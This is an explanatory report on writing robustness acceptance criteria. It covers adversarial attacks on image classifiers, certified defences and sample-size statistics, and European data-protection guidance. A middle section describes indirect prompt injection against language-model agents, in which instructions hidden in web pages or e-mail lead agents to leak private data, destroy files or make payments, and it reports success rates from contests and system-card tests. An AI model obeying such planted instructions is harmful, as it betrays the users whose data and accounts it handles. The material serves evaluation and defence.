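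Adversarial training requires several decisions before training begins. The perturbation budget is part of the training objective, so it must be set by then. The choice of attack also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at a large budget, the network adapted to that attack and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network must also be large enough. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task well put every image in the same class when trained against a strong attack. Adversarial training can also affect privacy and overfitting, which a later section covers.

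### The leaderboard in 2026

On 2 April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent and a clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) of 93.68 per cent. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still ranks it first. The model dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Of the 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 632 without an attack and another 1,997 only when attacked.

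The best robust accuracy among the listed models had risen faster before, from 44.04 per cent for the work of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87 per cent for a model from October 2020 and 71.07 per cent for one from 2023. An ordinary model on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78 per cent and a robust accuracy of zero. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the RobustBench leader reaches only 42.66 per cent with the same budget.

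Measured against the ordinary model on the list, robustness appears to reduce clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models with better ordinary ones and finds a larger gap. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier it considers is right 99.5 per cent of the time on unattacked images, and the leading robust model makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on them. Part of that gap comes from differences between the networks. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a related design, the 96 robust models that could be matched lose 7.59 points on average, though many of the matches are only approximate. Developers should therefore set the clean-accuracy threshold by comparison with the ordinary model they would otherwise deploy.

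### Defences that failed under new attacks

The benchmark exists because many published figures turned out to be wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one major conference that year that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The team broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had chosen.

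Their methods were fairly simple. Some defences first cleaned the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. The team ran the cleaning step to get the model's output, but calculated the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. Because the cleaned image is very similar to the original, this approximate gradient was good enough to guide the attack. For defences that changed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random changes. Four of the seven defences fell to zero accuracy when tested on their own. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was among the nine defences, and its claims held up.

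Attacks like these are adapted to the defence. After 2018, more researchers tried to adapt attacks to their own defences before publishing. According to Croce and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues still broke many such defences in 2020 with new adapted attacks. The people who design a defence may not be the best at working out how to defeat it.

Even an attack that wasn't adapted to each defence showed that many were weaker than reported. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

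Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of misleading gradients. For example, a one-step attack beats a longer one, or an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails. Checks for these signs are easy to run and worth including in a test plan, but a model that passes them may still have misleading gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise other researchers for treating the list as sufficient proof, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

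### Writing the attack into the criterion

The same model can pass or fail depending on the attack, even with the same images and budget. One model on RobustBench uses MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. It scores 72.08 per cent under AutoAttack and 68.94 per cent under an attack adapted to it, so it would meet a 70 per cent pass mark only under AutoAttack. Another MeanSparse model scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would put it first in the ranking if AutoAttack alone counted. The adapted attack, which uses the 2018 method for operations without a useful gradient, lowers its score to 73.10 per cent and puts it second. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and calls this model the most robust.

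The drop can be much larger. For one model using a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the reported figure was 52.4 per cent, but AutoAttack measured only 18.50 per cent. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had found many errors that the gradient-based attacks had missed, so they ran it again from 30 starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40 per cent. They added the warning to AutoAttack because of this case.

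The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 model with images computed on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, as an attacker without access to the model's parameters might. The model labelled 86.0 per cent of these images correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent when the attacker had its parameters.

The hypothetical criterion in the first section set a floor of 70 per cent and a budget of about 3 per cent but did not specify an attack. To complete it, the developer could require testers to run the full AutoAttack and then an attack adapted to the model, and to count an image as a failure if either succeeds.

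The adapted attack is hard to specify in advance because its designers need to see the model first. The developer can still decide beforehand who will design it, how much time and computing they get, and which warning signs require them to continue. Someone other than the defence's inventors should design the attack. A developer who postpones these decisions until the AutoAttack result is known will be tempted to stop testing if the model has passed.

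### Certificates from noisy copies

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, however good the attacks are. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Randomised smoothing can produce such certificates for networks too large for the solvers described in the previous section.

The developer makes many copies of the input image and adds different random noise to each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. This voting system is called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much.

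For noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, one can calculate how far the image may move before another label could win. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. In the worst case, an L2 change of size r reduces that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The label is safe as long as the result is above one half. Since Φ(0) is one half, the certified radius is

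r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The smoothed classifier will give the same label to every image within an L2 distance of 1.16 of the original, whatever method an attacker uses.

The developer has to estimate the bound p by sampling. If the developer accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of a wrong certificate, at least 688 noisy copies must all receive the same label to justify p = 0.99. If one copy receives a different label, the developer needs more copies. Each image therefore requires hundreds of runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

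A radius of 1.16 is more than twice the benchmark's L2 budget, but it doesn't cover the whole L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of 1.16 alters each colour value by only about 5/255. Turning one black pixel white exceeds the radius, with an L2 norm of 1.73. Rotating the picture slightly or adding a sticker will usually exceed it too.

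The certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so a criterion should count only images that are both correctly labelled and certified. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network to save computation loses it. Noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range makes photographs hard to recognise. The developer normally has to choose the noise level before training, train on noisy images and accept lower accuracy on clean images.

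Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their ranking because certified lower bounds often understate robustness considerably, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind. For models that were, the bounds can be very close. One network on RobustBench, certified by a different method, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent and scores 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73 per cent, so it is a poor classifier even when it is not under attack.

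### The margin of error on 10,000 images

Measured robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the measured accuracy and n is the number of images. For the leading model, that is √(0.7371 × 0.2629/10,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large, so the result is 73.71 per cent plus or minus 0.86 percentage points.

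The margin matters when a model scores near the pass mark. If the developer allows for it, as the bank did in the previous section, a model must score about 70.9 per cent on 10,000 images to meet a pass mark of 70. In April 2026 the fourth-placed model, at 71.07 per cent, would have passed, but the fifth, at 70.69 per cent, would have failed because its margin extends down to 69.80. With only 1,000 test images, a model would need about 72.8 per cent.

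Testers sometimes use fewer images to save computing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports results on a fixed quarter (2,500) of the CIFAR-10 test images, and says this makes its scores about 0.5 per cent higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is within the margin of error for 2,500 images, which is about 1.7 points. An example in the RobustBench software guide gives a robust accuracy of 54 per cent on 50 images, which is fine as a demonstration but has a margin of error of 14 points.

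A developer who wants a more precise measure of robust accuracy needs to test more images, because repeating the attack doesn't reduce the error from the choice of images. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a model with four sets of random starting points and got a robust accuracy of 62.82 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. The standard error from the choice of images is about thirty times as large.

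Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because images that are hard for one are often hard for the other. The top two models differ by 0.61 points, or 61 images. If they disagreed on 600 images, the standard error of the difference would be about √600, or 24 images, and the lead would probably be real. If they disagreed on 2,000, the standard error would be about 45 images, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Testers therefore need to keep the result for each image as well as the totals.

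The formula assumes that the test images are a random sample of what the model will meet in service, which is doubtful for a public collection that researchers have used for years to choose their methods. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a different attack would lower the score further. The adapted attack lowered the 75.28 per cent MeanSparse model's score by 2.18 points, more than twice the margin of error, and testing more images with the original attack would not have revealed this drop.

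### Do real attackers change pixels slightly?

An attacker who uploads a digital file can set every pixel exactly. Croce and colleagues accept the pixel budget as a realistic threat model when such an attacker is trying to get a picture past a copyright filter or an advertisement past a visual ad blocker. But the attacker often has no reason to stop at 8/255. If the picture only has to get past the filter, or if people don't mind it looking slightly odd, the attacker can crop it, tint it or add a frame. The attackers who got past the phishing detector mentioned in the first section used similar tricks.

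The mismatch is greater for physical attacks. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal and has no control over the camera or the light. Athalye and colleagues point out that adversarial training with an L∞ budget gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety once the model is deployed.

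"Necessary" may be too strong for a system whose attackers can't set pixels, but the test is still useful. A model that fails under a change nobody can see is relying on features that people don't use, and may well fail in other ways. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher accuracy on photographs from other sources. The fixed budget also makes results comparable, and a team that can't measure this simple kind of robustness correctly is unlikely to measure a more complicated kind. Copying 8/255 into an acceptance criterion because everyone else uses it is a mistake. For the identity-card check in the previous section, a bank would do better to start with the forgeries it has seen and then add the pixel test.

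The average over images can also mislead. Croce and colleagues found that robustness differed greatly between classes and was particularly low for deer under L∞ attacks. An attacker who can choose the picture will choose an easy one. An attacker who can't choose but may submit three photographs still has about a 60 per cent chance of fooling the leading model at least once (1 − 0.7371³), if the results for the three are independent. The bank's criterion allows for this by counting three photographs together, and a criterion for a system with several classes should also set a threshold for each class.

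### A minimum accuracy at each perturbation size

A single budget gives no information about what happens on either side of it. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, propose to measure accuracy at many perturbation sizes and to call a classifier functional only where it stays above a minimum, τ. Anything below the minimum counts as zero, since nobody would use the system. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where the classifier stops being functional:

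EVP(τ) = ∫₀^D a(δ) dδ

Here a(δ) is the accuracy when the attacker may make changes of size δ, and D is the smallest δ at which a(δ) falls below τ. The table shows two invented classifiers.

| Change allowed per colour value | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of classifier A | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy of classifier B | 88% | 84% | 79% | 73% | 66% |

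With a minimum of 70 per cent, A is functional up to 4/255 and B up to 6/255. Adding up the area between the measured points gives A a score of 435 and B 560 (in percentage points times steps of 1/255). With a minimum of 85 per cent, B is functional only without an attack, and A scores 275 and B 88. McCoppin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real CIFAR classifiers. Above a minimum of about 95 per cent, the ordinary model scored best, and as they lowered the minimum, the best scores went to models trained against larger and larger changes.

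The proposal to base the minimum accuracy on the costs and benefits of the application is sensible, but the default values for users without such information are far too low for acceptance. For ten classes the default is 25 per cent, so a classifier that is wrong three times out of four would still count as functional.

The area is less convincing as a measure of security because it gives equal weight to every size of change, as if the attacker picked one at random. A real attacker will use as much of the budget as helps. Since a larger budget includes all the smaller changes, true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. A classifier that reaches 70 per cent at 8/255 therefore reaches at least that at every smaller size, so one test at the largest size is enough to check a minimum that is the same for every size.

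Testing several perturbation sizes is worthwhile if the minimum accuracy differs between them. A developer could require 92 per cent accuracy without an attack, 85 per cent at 4/255 and 70 per cent at 8/255, on the grounds that smaller changes are harder for people to notice and so need a higher minimum. The developer has to set these figures before training. McCoppin and colleagues found that training against large changes lowers accuracy under small ones, so a developer who trains for 8/255 and only later decides that 2/255 matters most may have to train the model again.

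## Language-model agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that acts on its user's behalf, using tools to open web pages, read e-mail, edit files or click buttons on a screen. Developers can't set a pixel budget for an agent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, e-mail or other material that the agent reads during a task. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though the user had given it.

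Counting altered characters is not a useful way to measure an attack on text. A slightly altered photograph still looks the same to a person, but adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, and a paraphrase can replace most of the letters without changing the meaning. The attacker also often writes the whole web page or e-mail, in which case there is no original to compare it with.

The criterion therefore has to limit the attacker in other ways. It should state the attacker's goal, the tools and data the agent can access, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker can adapt the attack after seeing the agent's responses.

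### What takes the place of a budget

The attacker's goal matters because some goals are much easier to reach than others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked agents built on 22 different models. Indirect prompt injection got the agents to take a prohibited action 36.8 per cent of the time, breach confidentiality 29.8 per cent of the time and produce prohibited content 15.9 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only for prohibited content would therefore underestimate how vulnerable an agent is to the other two kinds of attack.

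The same model can be safe with one set of tools and unsafe with another. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, warns that attacks are especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and act for the user. Developers choose an agent's tools at the design stage. If they leave out the tool for sending messages, stolen data is much harder to get out, however often attacks succeed.

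The number of attempts should include every target the attacker reaches, not only repeated tries at one target. As Anthropic points out, a single instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read it and 0.2 per cent obey, the attacker takes over 200 agents with one attack.

Adaptive attacks matter for language models, as they did for image classifiers. A 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that defences judged on fixed test sets did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

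### Tests of Claude Opus 5

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and it includes results for both fixed and adaptive attacks.

The fixed attacks came from a contest with 28 scenarios, run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants tried to make agents do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Anthropic and its partners selected 1,130 entries that worked well across several models. Without safeguards, an attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services,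 which may include safeguards, so those models could be even weaker without them. But the attacks dated from early 2026, months before Opus 5 came out, and nobody had designed them for it.

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, with some human help. It tested browsing with attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) in 129 environments that it had kept out of the training data. A program checked whether each attack had worked. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

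| Environment | Scenarios and attempts at each | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The two figures in each cell measure different things, and a developer could truthfully report either. In coding, fewer than one attempt in 100 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

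"Adaptive" also needs a definition. In the coding test, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better. For previous models, Anthropic had reported a live contest in which participants attacked the newest model directly, but the contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card appeared.

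Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone notices. This argument is fair for an agent that a company has built for internal use. It is weaker for a product on general sale, because attackers can buy it and practise on their own copy without alerting anyone.

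The model's settings can matter as much as the attacker's skill. In coding, extended thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent, but in the browser it raised the rate from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent. A criterion should therefore name the setting that users will have. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported there.

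### Contests open to outsiders

A developer's tests of its own model need an outside check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. Every model was vulnerable, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, about 100 would have succeeded against even the most resistant one.

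The contest is only partly independent evidence. Gray Swan, which ran it, also supplies Anthropic's test tool, and Meta, which also develops models, employs some of the paper's authors. Anthropic's fixed benchmark builds on the same contest. Still, hundreds of outsiders are likely to find attacks that a developer's staff would miss. Some of the strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can reuse them against different targets.

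The 2025 contest was larger, with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts. Its 62,000 successes were 3.4 per cent of all attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7 per cent, presumably because the two figures use different counts of attempts. On a selected set of the attacks, the rate approached 100 per cent within ten queries for most models.

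That set became a benchmark, which Anthropic has since stopped reporting because its models were at or near the best possible score. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have also saturated commonly used robustness tests. A pass mark on such a test no longer separates good models from bad ones, so a developer who writes a benchmark into a criterion should also decide when to replace it.

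Differences between suppliers remain large. Gray Swan now publishes a tracker that includes newer models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For a company that builds an agent on another company's model, the choice of model may be its most important robustness decision.

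### From one attempt to a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a p = 1 per cent chance of success and the attacker makes k = 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

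Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model as 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100.

An average attack success rate can mislead, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 without safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent), all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. In the scenario that broke, 15 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5 per cent. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 54 per cent of the time, whereas the average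 rate implies only 5 per cent. The average therefore greatly understates the risk in that scenario and overstates it in most of the others.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, since an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. An instruction on a public web page reaches many copies of the same agent, which are likely to react alike, so the number taken over can vary widely between attacks. The earlier example's figure of 200 agents is an average over many attacks, and a particular attack might take over none or several thousand.

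A developer can avoid some of these problems by testing whole campaigns. A campaign is everything one attacker may try in one scenario, such as 100 attempts with time to adapt between them, and it succeeds if any attempt works. The developer then measures the risk over the whole campaign directly instead of calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt.

### How many failures are enough?

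Suppose a developer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The tester needs a run of failed attacks so long that an agent with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time. The requirement is

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The test requires at least 299 attacks, and the agent fails if any of them succeeds. The tester can't reverse a failure by running a few more attacks. A plan that allows one success requires 473 attacks, and the tester must choose between the two plans before starting.

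A system that passes this test may still have an attack success rate just under 1 per cent, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts an almost 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of 100-attempt campaigns succeed, the tester needs 299 campaigns without a success, or 29,900 attempts. The campaigns must be independent, although the attempts within each one may depend on one another. Running the same campaign 299 times in one scenario would reveal little about any other scenario.

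With its strongest safeguards, Opus 5 withstood all of the roughly 1,290 attempts in the browser test. If the attempts were independent, one could conclude that the attacker's success rate is below 0.23 per cent. But there were ten attempts per scenario, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios and conclude only that the attacker would succeed in fewer than 2.3 per cent of similar ones. The computer-use test has just 14 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded in one, so the true share could be as high as 30 per cent. Both calculations treat the scenarios as a random sample, but real attackers will look for scenarios where the model is vulnerable.

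### The model alone and the whole system

A criterion can be model-level, covering the model without safeguards, or system-level, covering the product people use, including its safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser, Anthropic tested a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

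Model-level and system-level criteria can lead to opposite decisions. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so it would fail almost any model-level criterion but pass the system-level one. The system-level result is more relevant to users of Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran this test, because Cowork always runs with at least the probes. A company that builds its own agent on the model without safeguards can't rely on that result.

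Safeguards don't always help so much. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes lowered the attack success rate in computer use from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate by the 200th attempt of 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A developer therefore has to test the complete system rather than subtract a standard allowance for safeguards from the model's result.

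Anthropic expects the two layers of auto mode to fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points is a good idea, but, as with the bank's two image models, an attacker who can practise against both layers can look for a way past both. Anthropic does not say whether its red-teamers had practised against auto mode.

The prompt-injection results also omit how often the safeguards stop legitimate work. Like the bank's criterion for genuine cards, a system-level criterion needs a minimum success rate on ordinary tasks.

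Anthropic also reported figures with and without probes for its adaptive tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). In those tests, the small model largely matched Anthropic's leading ones, but on a separate Gray Swan benchmark it was less resistant to hidden commands than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. A company whose acceptance criterion specified only one of these tests might have reached a different decision if it had chosen the other.

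### Results without a pass mark

The card for Opus 5 gives results for prompt injection but no pass mark. Anthropic may have an internal limit, but readers can't tell what attack success rate, if any, would have delayed the release. In other areas, the company publishes thresholds in advance. For example, its Responsible Scaling Policy describes how much help with chemical or biological weapons a model must be able to give before stricter rules apply. Those thresholds are in words, not percentages, but they give outsiders something besides the previous model to compare results with.

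Without a pass mark, the obvious comparison is with earlier models. Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8, against which attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards. But a model can improve greatly on a weak predecessor and still be unsuitable for a particular job. Buyers applying their own pass mark need results for the kind of agent they plan to use. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 separated coding, browsing and other uses, and that other developers' cards did not.

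Cisco, which sells security products, has proposed thresholds that would apply before release. One, described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, calls for a manual review if attacks spread over a conversation succeed more than 15 percentage points more often than single messages. Cisco's attacks seem to have been conversations with the model, not instructions planted in what it reads, but for either kind of attack the rule is flawed because it limits only the gap between the two success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would need a review because its rate rose from 2.7 per cent for single messages to 24.7 per cent for conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro would not, although its rates were 64.9 and 30.9 per cent. A limit on the gap needs to be combined with a limit on the success rate itself, just as the limits on lost accuracy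 in the draft ISO/IEC standard need a limit on accuracy itself.

A buyer can set a pass mark even if the developer hasn't. Suppose a law firm wants an agent that reads incoming e-mail and drafts replies. The attacker wants a confidential document sent outside the firm, can buy the same product to practise on, and can send 100 e-mails before the firm's filter blocks them. The firm could require that none of 299 such campaigns, each in a different scenario, succeed against the complete system, and that the agent still complete 95 per cent of ordinary tasks. It could also set a looser limit on successful attacks against the model without safeguards, so that a faulty update to the probes doesn't leave the agent defenceless.

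Writing 299 realistic scenarios is a lot of work, and Anthropic's largest adaptive test has 129. If none of 59 campaigns succeeded, the firm could claim only that the success rate is below 5 per cent. If that isn't good enough for client files, it may be cheaper to change the design so that a lawyer approves every attachment before it leaves the firm.

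## European data-protection guidance on what to decide and what to test

A machine-learning model can reveal the data it was trained on. If that data concerns identifiable people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply to the model itself. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives people rights over their data, such as the right to have it corrected or erased. It doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. European authorities have published guidance on which privacy measures to take and when, and on how to judge whether a model is anonymous.

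### Four phases in the German guidance

In June 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, adopted a guide for developers of AI systems, the *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025). It divides a system's life into four phases: design, development, introduction, and operation and monitoring. For each phase, it covers seven goals, including data minimisation, integrity and confidentiality.

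The design phase covers requirements, planning and the collection of raw data. In a single sentence under confidentiality, the authorities name differential privacy and regularisation as general countermeasures against leaks of training data. They recommend no settings for either. They also advise developers to check that their data sources are trustworthy, partly to guard against poisoning, and to prefer models that they can retrain quickly if someone asks for their data to be erased.

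Development consists of data preparation, training and validation. In this phase, developers set target values for validation, such as an error tolerance for a classifier, and test robustness with noisy data. They must also check whether ordinary use or an attack could make the model output its training data unchanged.

At the introduction stage, the developer installs the system and has to decide what to deliver with it. Some simple programs classify a new case by comparing it with stored training examples, so they can't run without those examples. A neural network can run without its training data, which should stay with the developer.

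Once the system is running, developers should repeat the quality checks, detect evasion attacks and have red teams attack the system regularly. If outsiders can query the model, developers must prevent them from extracting training data.

The guide introduces some measures too late. It first mentions evasion under operation, when a developer can still add a filter but would have to retrain the model to make it more robust. The earlier tests with noisy data are no substitute for testing with attacks. Similarly, a developer who wants differential privacy to help prevent extraction in operation must choose it before training. The Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledges that the phases overlap and that some measures could go in other phases, so developers should use the guide as a checklist and work out the timing themselves.

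Under the draft ISO/IEC standard, developers should set robustness thresholds at inception but may postpone them. The German authorities place target values in the development phase and don't say whether developers must set them before training starts. Developers could therefore fit the targets to a finished model, as they could under the ISO/IEC draft. ISO/IEC require a justification for each threshold, whereas the German authorities ask developers to justify the amount of data they use but not their target values. However, the German authorities also say that developers should estimate in the design phase, when specifying a system, how much data they will need to reach its target values. This suggests that the targets should be set earlier, because developers can't make the estimate without them.

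### Where deduplication belongs

The German guide doesn't mention deduplication. It comes closest in its remarks on filtering data and correcting errors during data preparation, but doesn't connect either with confidentiality.

Deduplication spans more than one phase. At the design stage, the developer decides what counts as a repeat (a whole document or a passage of 50 words, for example), whether near-copies count and how many copies may stay. The developer then removes the repeats during data preparation, which the German scheme assigns to development. Between these steps, the developer collects the data and may find that the rule needs changing. For example, if every report from a hospital ends with the same legal notice, a rule against repeated passages will remove thousands of copies of the notice without protecting any patients.

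Developers should also remove duplicate records before they split the data into training and test sets. The German authorities say that developers must not use the same data for both, but copies of one record can end up in both sets unnoticed. Duplicates also distort tests for memorisation, because the model will seem to have memorised less than it has if some of the comparison records have copies in the training data.

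Regularisation and differential privacy also require developers to make a decision in one phase and do the work in another. The table shows this division for these measures and for output filters, which block certain answers from a finished model.

| Measure | Decision at the design stage | Where it takes effect | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | What counts as a repeat, and how many copies may stay | Data preparation | Count the remaining repeats before training, then attack the trained model |
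| Regularisation | Which techniques to use, and which settings to try | Training | Attack the trained model |
| Differential privacy | Unit of privacy, epsilon and delta | Training | Calculate the guarantee from the training procedure, then attack the trained model |
| Output filters | Which answers to block | Operation | Attack the complete system |

Of these measures, only filters are easy to add later, but they leave the data in the model. The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore accepts them only as a stopgap when someone has a right to erasure. The developer must then retrain the model without that person's data or make it "unlearn" the data, and show that nobody can still use the model to identify the data as training data, which amounts to passing a membership-inference test.

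### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities work together, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and said that authorities have to judge each model individually. A model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data from its training set, for example by imitating a particular person's voice.

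Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data. One is the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, including by methods that give only a probable answer. The other is the likelihood that someone obtains the data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Those means depend on the training data, how the developer releases the model, the other information an attacker could find, cost, time, and the available technology. A public model may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use. Even if the developer plans to let people only query the model, authorities should consider what someone with direct access to it could do.

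The EDPB's list of design measures covers much more than the German design phase, because the EDPB uses "development" for everything before deployment. The EDPB says authorities should look at how the developer selected data sources, whether it filtered or pseudonymised the data (for example, by replacing names with codes), and which training methods it chose. These methods include regularisation to reduce overfitting and, "crucially", privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. The list also covers limits on outputs, which may not stop someone with direct access to the model. Deduplication is missing from this list too.

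No measure on the list is conclusive. This matters especially for regularisation, because a model can memorise individual records without overfitting. Authorities should also ask for audits, such as code reviews, to confirm that the developer carried out the design as planned.

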